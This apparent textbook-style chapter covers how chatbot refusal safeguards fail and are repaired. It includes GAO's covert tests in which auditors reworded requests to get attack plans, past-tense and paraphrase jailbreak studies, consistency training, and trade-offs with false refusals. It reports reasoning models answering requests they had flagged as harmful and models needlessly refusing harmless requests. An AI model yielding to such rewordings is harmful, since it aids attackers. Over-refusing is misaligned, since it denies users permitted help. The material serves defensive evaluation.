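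Some published results can't be turned into a failure rate. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The next month, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked one known technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't apply to other rewordings, especially ones nobody had tried when Anthropic built the classifier.

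The result of a test also depends on the effort put into the attack. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated attacker had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, across eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The automated attacker took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had run for weeks or months. A safeguard that survives a human contest may therefore fail against a faster automated search. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated testing of Astra used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under attack. Few outsiders could afford to repeat that testing.

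Astra's published rates also don't isolate the effect of wording, because OpenAI gives no matching rate for undisguised versions of the biology requests used for the 97.3% figure.

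## What the US government's covert chatbot tests of 2026 show

Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. All four chatbots gave the auditors information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO dated its report October 16, 2026 and released it on November 18. The finding is serious, but some headlines and political statements about it go beyond the evidence.

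### How GAO ran the tests

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and the economy. After consulting experts, the auditors chose two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. They selected the four most used platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned each one a letter from A to D and a scenario, with two platforms per scenario. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the auditors ran the test once per platform. GAO has not published the prompts or said which company each letter represents.

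In each test, the auditors triggered a safeguard, got around it with techniques that GAO calls common, and obtained a plan from the platform in under 12 hours. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

These checks were more demanding than most of the grading in published tests. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that GAO's investigators noticed a road in the wrong place on a map. An AI judge that rates how specific and convincing an answer is would probably miss that error. GAO still concluded that the information from all four platforms was sufficient to plan and execute an attack. The conclusion rests partly on expert opinion, because the auditors could validate only the parts of the plans that were safe to check.

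Secrecy made the tests more realistic. GAO (2007) wrote that covert operations in which investigators posed as employees or carried counterfeit documents gave Congress "irrefutable evidence" of how agencies handle threats under "live" conditions. The chatbot tests were also live, since the companies couldn't prepare for them. The auditors faced the finished product's protections, including account suspensions, which a test of the model alone would leave out.

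### What the refusals and the later answers establish

Each platform initially refused, which shows that at least one of its safeguards recognized something objectionable in the auditors' prompts. This rules out the simplest explanation of the results, that the platforms would answer any request on these subjects. The headline of CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* continues "when asked to", which leaves out the refusals.

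GAO's results table makes it hard to tell which safeguard acted, because a single row covers whether a platform denied requests, removed information or suspended the account. A denial may come from the model or from an input filter. If a platform removes information it has already displayed, the model probably answered the request and a later check caught it. A suspension is a decision about the user. All four platforms have a "yes" in this row, but each could have responded differently.

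The later answers show that a determined person could get past these safeguards in spring 2026. One success per platform is enough to show this, but not to establish how often attempts like GAO's would succeed. A single successful attempt can't rule out a success rate as low as 5% at the usual 95% confidence level, because at that rate it would still have had a 5% chance of succeeding.

Combining the four results helps only if the platforms are equally vulnerable. If they share a success rate *p*, the chance of four successes in four attempts is *p*⁴. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.47, so the shared rate would probably be above 47%. But platforms may well differ, and the figure would apply only to an attempt lasting up to 12 hours by auditors like GAO's, not to a single message.

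The calculation also requires a stopping rule, which is a decision made in advance about when to give up. Suppose a platform has a 20% chance of giving way in each hour of testing, independently of the other hours. An auditor who stops after 12 hours will succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.20)^12 ≈ 0.93.

A platform with a constant chance of failing on each attempt, however small, will eventually fail if an auditor keeps trying. Four successes are therefore much more impressive if the auditors had only a few hours than if they could continue indefinitely.

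The results don't support a ranking either. The auditors assigned scenarios to platforms at random, but with only two platforms per scenario, this couldn't balance out differences between the scenarios. If Platform A complied sooner than Platform C, the reason could be the platform, the scenario's subject or luck. On the yes-or-no questions in GAO's table, the platforms differ only in whether they suggested a time for the attack, which three did and one didn't. That isn't evidence that the fourth is safer, because the auditors' conversations with it may have gone differently.

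GAO's tests also can't show how much the rewording contributed. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, described four tests in all, one for each platform, so auditors ran no separate test in which they repeated the direct request. After a refusal, an auditor may change the wording, ask for less, add a reason or try again. Any of these could produce the next answer, and Larsen's repeated trials showed that trying again can do so with small open models.

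### How good answers can add up to a failed conversation

One of the companies, which GAO hasn't named, discussed more than 300 of the auditors' prompts with the agency. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), company representatives said that about a third had led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh said this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but that the auditors got the information they wanted anyway.

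Both accounts can be accurate, and there are several ways that could happen. The simplest is that a few bad answers are lost in the rounding. If 99% of replies comply with a company's policy, and each reply is independent of the others, the chance that all 300 comply is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

A platform that follows its own policy in 99% of its answers would still break it at least once in 95% of tests with 300 answers each. Three bad answers in a test would hardly affect a breakdown of the results into thirds.

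It's also possible that no single answer broke the policy, as with the book-club assistant, whose four clues identified the murderer only when combined.

Refusing a question doesn't erase what the reader has already learned. Suppose the assistant gives each of the four clues in one out of three tries, and otherwise refuses or changes the subject. If the tries are independent, the reader needs an average of three tries per clue, or 12 questions in all. The reader then knows who did it, even though the assistant has turned them away about eight times. A refusal only makes a patient user send one more message, unless it has a lasting effect, such as stricter filtering for the rest of the conversation or a suspended account.

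The company and the auditors may also disagree about individual replies. A reply that redirects the user by explaining how investigators detect a crime could count as safe under a company's policy and still tell an attacker what to avoid. Settling these disagreements requires the full conversations and a grading rule both sides accept, but GAO withheld the prompts from the public to prevent misuse.

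### Information that was already available

GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says that the platforms combined it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", and that AI can fill gaps in the knowledge of less skilled people. Refusing could therefore still protect people, even though a determined attacker could find the same facts elsewhere.

The dispute depends on what holds attackers back. If they already have the time and skill to collect and organize the facts, a chatbot adds little. But if many give up because the research is slow or confusing, a faster method could increase the number of attacks, even if every fact is in a library. That is plausible, and it's a good reason not to dismiss the tests just because the information was public.

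However, GAO didn't measure the time saved. All four tests used a chatbot, so the "weeks or months" doesn't come from a comparison group working without one. GAO also cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its auditors knew how to get around safeguards and could ask experts which parts of a plan were sound. A beginner might take longer, or might follow a plan without noticing its mistakes. Researchers could test how much a chatbot helps by giving people of similar skill the same task, half with a chatbot and half with an ordinary search engine, and having experts grade the results without knowing which tool each person used.

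### How the companies and Congress responded

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. But it told GAO that it couldn't verify the findings, and it disputed the comparison between the models. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remains, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. All four companies said they had strengthened their models or safeguards since the spring.

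The companies are right that the products have changed since the spring, which limits what the tests show about the current versions. But a general statement that safeguards have improved isn't evidence that GAO's auditors would fail if they repeated the tests now. OpenAI's published results show that GPT-6 Astra does much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on disguised biology requests, but neither of GAO's scenarios was about biology.

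Anthropic had difficulty verifying the findings partly because the testing was covert. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. But to investigate a failure, a company needs to find the conversations in its own records, which requires the account names and times. GAO's older covert operations ended with a "corrective action briefing", in which investigators told the tested organization what they had done and, where necessary, suggested remedies.

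Anthropic's concession about misrepresented purposes also points to a problem that better recognition alone won't solve. Walsh told FedScoop that working out the reason behind a question is "currently beyond this technology". A human expert couldn't verify that reason from a typed message either, just as the book-club assistant can't tell whether a reader is really a teacher.

The report quickly led to plans for hearings in Congress. Hassan, a Democrat who will chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee when the new Congress takes over in January 2027, said that one of her first hearings as chair would focus on AI risks. She said that a terrorist could get "a concrete playbook" from an AI platform in less than 12 hours. That fairly describes what GAO's auditors did in the spring, but it assumes that a terrorist would be as capable as they were and that the platforms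 haven't improved since.

Hassan also said that the threat is "no longer theoretical". The best evidence for this comes from outside GAO's tests. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, and that an AI company disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. These cases show that people try to misuse chatbots, and GAO's tests show that the safeguards can fail. Hassan also predicted that without action by Congress, a major AI-planned attack is a question of "when — not if", but neither the cases nor the tests can establish that.

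A few months before the tests, GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025) stated that no current system was immune to misuse. The covert tests demonstrated this weakness in named, widely used products, with plans that experts had checked. Legislators can use that demonstration to argue for outside testing or for duties that apply to every large provider, but not for stricter rules for one company than another.

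### What a rerun would have to include

Replaying the spring prompts on current products would be of limited use, because the auditors chose at least some of their messages in response to earlier refusals, and those messages may make little sense after a different reply. Measuring success rates would require new attempts and several controls.

| Addition | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Both scenarios on all four platforms, with several testers for each | Do the platforms differ, or only the scenarios and testers? |
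| A limit on hours and messages, set in advance | How often does an attempt of this size succeed? |
| The direct request in fresh conversations, as many times as the testers send messages | How much comes from asking repeatedly? |
| A neutral conversation of similar length, followed by the direct request | How much comes from having a long conversation? |
| Harmless requests on the same subjects | Does the platform refuse the whole subject? |
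| Dates, product versions and account names, given to each company afterwards | Which layer failed? |

Testers should use separate accounts for the control arm, which consists of direct requests. Hundreds of openly harmful messages are likely to get an account suspended, and that would interrupt any other tests run from it. Experts should grade each conversation as a whole, without knowing which platform produced it.

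Even a large rerun would give only rough comparisons between platforms. With ten testers for each scenario on each platform, there would be 4 × 2 × 10 = 80 attempts, which could take up to 960 hours at 12 hours each. Suppose one platform gave way in 16 of its 20 attempts and another in 10 of 20. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the 30-point difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.143,

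and the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 58 points. The auditors could say that the first platform was probably weaker, but not by how much. Reliably ranking four platforms with smaller differences would take several hundred attempts.

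## Reducing the weakness and testing whether the repair worked

If a model refuses a direct request but answers a rewording of it, the model has learned to refuse a narrower range of requests than its developer intended. No training set can contain every wording, so developers rely on the model to generalize from the refusals it was trained on to similar requests it has never seen. Two studies from 2024 measured how well this works, and one also tried a repair.

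### Two studies from 2024

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and had GPT-3.5 Turbo put each one into the past tense 20 times. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o, the largest increase, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B.

These rates depend on which model judges the responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rate for GPT-4o was 88%, while a Llama model with stricter instructions gave 65%. Some past-tense versions may also ask for something different from the original request. For example, "Write a review that gives away the ending" could become "How did reviewers give away endings?", which the book-club assistant can answer without revealing an ending. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that the technique sometimes failed on very specific requests, such as one for a poem about a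 particular event.

The future tense worked less well, reaching 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training sets may have contained more harmful requests about the future, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The study didn't test either explanation. It also cites evidence that refusal training in English carries over to other languages, so a model can generalize across languages without generalizing across tenses.

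In the second study, *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) also started from 100 JailbreakBench requests. For each one, they had a model write about 1,000 paraphrases and about 1,000 natural-sounding questions on closely related points, without telling it to get around refusals. GPT-4o refused all 100 original requests at temperature zero.

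| GPT-4o's answers | Paraphrases | Related questions |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with at least 1 version answered | 67% | 89% |
| Originals with at least 10 versions answered | 38% | 68% |
| Originals with at least 100 versions answered | 6% | 8% |
| Average number answered per 1,000 versions | 22 | 36 |

GPT-4o answered fewer than 4% of the related questions. The 89% rate is higher because it counts a success if any of 1,000 attempts worked. The claim that GPT-4o "complied with over 90% of reworded requests", in the published summary of a later talk, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts* (Addepalli, 2025), is a misreading.

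Repetition alone probably can't explain the 89%. When the researchers sent each of the 100 originals 100 times at a temperature of 0.5, GPT-4o answered 3 of them at least once. Ten times as many tries can raise a best-of-*K* rate at most tenfold, so 1,000 repeats should reach no more than about 30%. Errors by the judge are a bigger worry. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, about 63% of the originals would have at least one false success. Such a judge would almost never make ten such errors on the same original, so the second row of the table is better evidence than the first.

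The study also shows that refusal training generalizes quite far. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 29% of the original requests and an average of 26.4% of the paraphrases, while GPT-4o answered an average of 2.2% of the paraphrases. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the newer models' training data included the original requests. If so, GPT-4o's refusals carried over from those requests to about 98% of the paraphrases, but the remaining 2% were enough for a persistent user to get an answer on most subjects.

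### What later models changed

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Within 20 past-tense tries, o1-mini answered 84% of the requests and o1-preview 78%. When the models answered, the summaries of their reasoning typically noted that the request might be harmful, but the models often went ahead because the question was about the past. They seem to have accepted the past-tense context rather than failed to recognize the harm. Their answers tended to be less specific than those of earlier models, so a judge that measured usefulness would have reported lower rates.

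OpenAI has since changed how it trains refusals, and GPT-6 Astra refuses far more disguised requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The tests behind that comparison used different requests, so they don't show whether the past-tense weakness is gone. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (September 2026) still treats it as well established that rewording a request changes whether a model refuses.

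### Adding reworded examples to the training set

The most direct repair is to train the assistant on the wordings it failed to refuse. The publisher would take some requests for the ending, reword each in several ways, pair every version with a refusal, and mix these examples with ordinary conversations so that the assistant doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, chosen at random from their 100, and paired each version with the same short apology. They tested on the other 50 requests. They kept the 394 refusals fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations, then measured false refusals on 100 harmless requests about the same topics.

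| Refusals as a share of training examples | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Success in 20 past-tense tries | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked on requests the model hadn't trained on. It reduced the success rate of reworded harmful requests from 24% to 0%, but raised false refusals from 6% to 22%. The researchers note that adding more ordinary conversations to the training data would probably improve this trade-off.

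The rates before and after the repair seem to come from different sets of requests. The original model's rates under other judges were 47% and 73%, but 50 requests can only produce even percentages, so its row probably covers all 100. Because the split was random, this adds noise but no obvious bias. A result of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. More importantly, the training and test examples were all in the past tense, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repaired model would refuse harmful requests reworded as roleplay, or even in the future tense.

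### Training for the same decision in every wording

In consistency training, the publisher sends the assistant the direct request, saves its refusal, and then trains it to give the same reply when the request appears inside the novelist scene. Nobody has to write new refusals, and the saved replies follow the model's current rules because the current model produced them.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, from Google DeepMind, reports that training Gemini 2.5 Flash to give the same reply to both wordings cut the attack success rate on one set of disguised requests from 67.8% to 2.9%. A second version trains the model's internal activity, rather than its reply, to be the same for both wordings. The two versions made different trade-offs between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, based on results averaged over two sets of each.

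| What the training makes consistent | Harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| The internal activity | 38.1% | 88.3% |

The harmless sets contained only 191 requests, and the confidence intervals for 75.5% and 88.3% overlap. The researchers expect that adding harmless examples to the training would reduce the false refusals, but they left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

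Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that training on saved replies leads a model to memorize the examples. In their version, the model in training writes a fresh reply to the reworded request at every step. A frozen copy of the original model sees the direct request instead, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) of that reply. For the token *yₜ*, the training signal is

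*δₜ* = log *P*(*yₜ* | reworded request, earlier tokens) − log *P*_frozen(*yₜ* | direct request, earlier tokens).

Training pushes the average of *δ* down. Suppose the assistant would begin its reply to the novelist's friend with "It" (as in "It was the doctor") half the time, but the frozen copy, which was given the plain question, would do so once in 1,000 tries. Then *δ* for that first token is log(0.5/0.001) ≈ 6.2, and training makes the assistant less likely to begin this way.

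Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 HarmBench requests, with each model writing new replies throughout the training, and tested them on 100 other requests. Attack success fell from 32–38% to 0–1%. Training on saved replies instead lowered it to 0–4%, but one model, gpt-oss-20b, then scored below 10% on three tests of general ability and refused many more harmless requests. Training on new replies also blocked about 99% of attacks by a program trained to defeat each repaired model, but it needs more computing because the model has to keep writing them.

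Both methods assume that the added context is irrelevant. In one published example, a user asks for a film scene in which a scammer deceives a victim, and the model trained with the new method refuses. That is a success only if the rule forbids such scenes. If the publisher lets teachers learn the ending to write an exam, pairing a teacher's request with a refusal would train the assistant to ignore a good reason. Developers therefore have to check the pairs as carefully for training as for testing. They also have to check the replies to the direct requests, because if one is wrong, consistency training teaches the model to give the same wrong reply to the reworded versions.

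*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other parts of the model's internal activity and to multi-turn conversations. Developers may not always need these methods. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), which studies programs that control robots from written instructions, found that an explicit consistency term gave no measurable benefit over ordinary training on reworded instructions. This result may not hold for refusals, but the simpler method is a sensible baseline.

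### Training on reasons instead of stock refusals

Most refusals in training sets consist of a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", followed by a reason. In their September 2026 study, Kim and Kim tested what a model learns from each part. They took 256 harmful requests with refusals, edited the refusals in different ways, mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary examples, and trained a separate copy of the model on each mix. These are the shares of requests that Llama 3.1 8B then answered. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests that look harmful.

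| Reply in the training set | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then reason | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

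In the second row, a polite, neutral opening did almost as much damage as a refusal. Much of the problem therefore comes from repeating the same opening after every harmful request, because the model can learn to produce it in response to a single suspicious word. A reason has to mention what is wrong with the request, which gives the model more to learn from.

In a further experiment, Kim and Kim attached the refusal sentence only to replies to requests containing one chosen word, about 51 of the 256 examples. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, while models trained with a different word answered 88% to 90% of the same requests. About 50 examples were therefore enough to make a word trigger refusals.

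Kim and Kim describe the safety of the reason-only models as comparable. That holds for Llama on AdvBench, but the share of MaliciousInstruct requests answered rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral 7B. These increases are small compared with the gain in harmless answers, but a developer whose rule covers severe harm might not accept them.

Training on reasons alone also didn't make the models much better at resisting rewording. Across four test sets that include disguised attacks, Llama answered an average of 20% of harmful requests after reason-only training and 21% after training on stock refusals with reasons. The method is therefore mainly useful for offsetting the false refusals that other repairs cause. In the book club example, the training reply would become "Naming the murderer would spoil the last chapter for members who are still reading", with no apology before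 it.

### Rewarding safe partial answers

OpenAI's safe-completion training focuses on the model's answer instead of the request. It scores the answer for both safety and helpfulness, so the penalty for a harmful answer doesn't depend on how well the request hid its purpose. The model still has to learn to avoid harmful answers across many wordings, and the scoring program has to recognize those answers. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that rejecting harmful outputs is easier than anticipating every input that could lead to them.

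Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, which was trained this way, with the older o3. GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was more helpful. The two models also differ in other ways, but controlled experiments on the training method had results in the same direction. The penalty grows with the severity of the harm, so a small disclosure is penalized less than a complete one. That suits a rule about degrees of danger, but it might not suit the publisher, because several small clues can together identify the murderer.

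A related method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), makes refusals more useful without changing which requests the model refuses. It steers the reply towards an explanation and a constructive alternative while the model is writing it.

No training method has solved the whole problem. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen and colleagues used three open models to compare ordinary refusal training, training on written reasoning, and training on preferred replies. None of the methods achieved all three of the study's goals: refusals that don't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behavior that developers can correct with small edits.

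### Why refusing more wordings can block harmless requests

Xue and colleagues found that refusal training can teach a model to associate refusal with harmless features of the harmful examples. Each reworded example added to repair the weakness introduces more harmless phrases that could trigger refusals.

The same March 2026 study also tested a remedy, training the model on the harmless remainder of each request, paired with a normal answer. In the book club example, the question about the murderer would be matched with a harmless one about the detective. The study compared training on 248 of these matched examples with training on about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The model was a version of Llama 3 with most of its refusals already removed.

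| Test | Before training | General harmless examples | Matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School mathematics problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmless lookalikes refused (OR-Bench, hard set) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples clearly did better on harmless requests, but the comparison makes them look more effective than they are. The other model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, so almost any change would have helped. Xue and colleagues also write that their method brought refusals below the starting level, but the table shows that it did not.

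The reinforcement learning experiment is a fairer comparison, because neither version of the model refused any mathematics problems. Using matched examples instead of general ones reduced refusals of JailbreakBench's harmless requests from 67% to 18%, but increased answers to SORRY-Bench's harmful requests from 8% to 25%.

The results also depend on how closely the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched examples with looser versions that dropped some of the original content, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while harmful answers fell from 8% to about 4%. A developer can therefore adjust the balance between needless refusals and harmful answers by choosing harmless examples that match more or less closely. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* similarly recommends training filters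 on graded rewordings of both harmful and harmless requests.

### Contradictory decisions about harmless requests

A false-refusal rate doesn't show whether a model's mistakes follow a pattern that users can understand. Two assistants could have the same rate even if one refuses every question about the last chapter, including who published it, while the other answers "When was the last chapter written?" but refuses the same question reworded as "What year does the last chapter date from?"

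Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a test set called ParaGuard to detect such contradictions. They took 2,000 requests from three public sets meant to provoke false refusals and wrote five variants of each, about 10,000 in all. Each variant had to stay close to the original in meaning, with an embedding similarity of at least 0.60, but could not match it almost character for character.

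For each refused request, they find the five most similar requests that the model answered. They then calculate how differently the model processed the refused request and each of those five, combining three measures into one score. The confusion rate is the share of refused requests whose average score is at least 0.75.

| Model | False refusals | Average score | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
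| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% |

The two models refused equally often, but their confusion rates differ by a factor of about 100. Anonto and colleagues conclude that the overall refusal rate misses real differences in consistency. The idea is sound, but the factor of 100 depends heavily on the threshold. The models' average scores differ by only 0.067, and the threshold of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average and far above Qwen's. If the scores follow a bell curve with the published spread, a threshold of 0.70 would give confusion rates of about 83% for Mistral and 19% for Qwen.

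A high score is also ambiguous. It means that the model processed the refused and answered requests differently, but the requests may really be different. A similarity of 0.60 is a loose standard for a paraphrase, and the nearest neighbors don't have to come from the same group of variants. The test for harmlessness is also weak, because Anonto and colleagues kept requests that automatic classifiers gave middling risk scores, between 0.30 and 0.70. Some of the refusals may therefore be correct.

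A simpler measure is the share of groups of harmless paraphrases in which the model answers some versions and refuses others. It works like the label flip rate for filters. People need to check that the paraphrases in each group are harmless and equivalent. The tester should also run each version more than once, since chance can produce a mix of answers and refusals.

### How to retest a repaired model

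Before training begins, the developer should split both the requests and the kinds of rewording into training and test sets. For example, the developer could train the model on synonyms and paraphrases, and keep roleplay and multi-turn conversations for the test. Withholding a few paraphrases isn't enough, because they resemble the ones in the training set.

| | Kinds of rewording used in the repair | Kinds held out |
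|---|---|---|
| **Requests used in the repair** | Did the assistant learn its examples? | Does the repair work when a familiar request arrives in an unfamiliar form? |
| **New requests** | Did it learn to handle this kind of rewording? | Does it respond to what the reader is asking for? |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's repair experiment fills only the bottom left cell, but another of their results shows why the right-hand column matters. Strings of characters that a search program had found to defeat an older model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on only 1% to the later GPT-4o. According to the same judge, past-tense versions worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% to GPT-4o. A tester who tried only the character strings would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved, even though GPT-4o was easier to get around with the past tense.

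The test also needs a second copy of the model, trained for just as long with the same settings but without the reworded examples. Any extra training on refusals may make a model more cautious, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that the rewordings helped. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* used such a control. Robots trained on reworded instructions beat the control by 27 percentage points (95% interval 21 to 34) on phrasings withheld from training, after adjusting for performance on the original instructions, which was about equal.

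Every forbidden request in the retest still needs a matching harmless request reworded the same way, because some repairs will have taught the assistant to refuse roleplay in general.

The report should give the rate of forbidden requests answered and the rate of harmless requests refused, separately for each kind of rewording and with the same number of tries before and after the repair. A single average can hide a failure. If the repaired assistant answers 1% of paraphrased forbidden requests and 31% of those framed as roleplay, the average is 16%, about half the failure rate for roleplay.

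The developer should repeat the test after every update to the model, its system prompt or its filters, since a change made for another purpose can undo the repair. The test also needs a new held-out kind of rewording once developers have trained on the old one. For example, if they train on the roleplay requests the model failed to refuse, roleplay is no longer held out.

### When a repair is worth its cost

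Suppose a repair cuts the share of forbidden requests that the book-club assistant answers from 32% to 6%, but raises the share of harmless requests it refuses from 3% to 15%. Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how many requests of each kind the assistant receives.

| Harmless share of requests | Disclosures prevented per 10,000 requests | Extra false refusals per 10,000 requests | Extra false refusals per disclosure prevented |
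|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,300 | 600 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 260 | 1,080 | 4 |
| 99% | 26 | 1,188 | 46 |
| 99.9% | 2.6 | 1,199 | 461 |

If disclosures and false refusals are equally bad, the repair reduces the total number of errors only when fewer than about 68% of requests are harmless. Few products receive that many forbidden requests. But a disclosure may be much worse than a false refusal. If it is *w* times as bad, and *h* is the harmless share, the repair is a gain when

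*w* × 0.26 × (1 − *h*) > 0.12 × *h*.

When 99% of traffic is harmless, the repair is worthwhile only if *w* is above 46. A publisher would probably decide that preventing one spoiled novel isn't worth annoying 46 readers. If the harmful requests were for help with a biological weapon, *w* could be in the millions, and the same repair would be an easy choice.

The calculation changes if the 15% was measured on harmless twins, which resemble forbidden requests much more than ordinary messages do. Suppose only 5% of harmless messages are that similar, and the assistant never refuses the rest. With 99% harmless traffic, the repair would then cause about 59 extra false refusals per 10,000 requests, or 2.3 for each disclosure prevented. The developer therefore needs a sample of real traffic as well as the twins. Testing on twins reveals false refusals well but greatly overstates how often ordinary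 users will meet them.

The figure of 26 prevented disclosures also depends on each reader asking only once. If a reader tries 20 rewordings and each has an independent 6% chance of success, the probability of getting the ending is still 1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 71%. The repair mostly delays such readers unless the publisher also limits repeated attempts.
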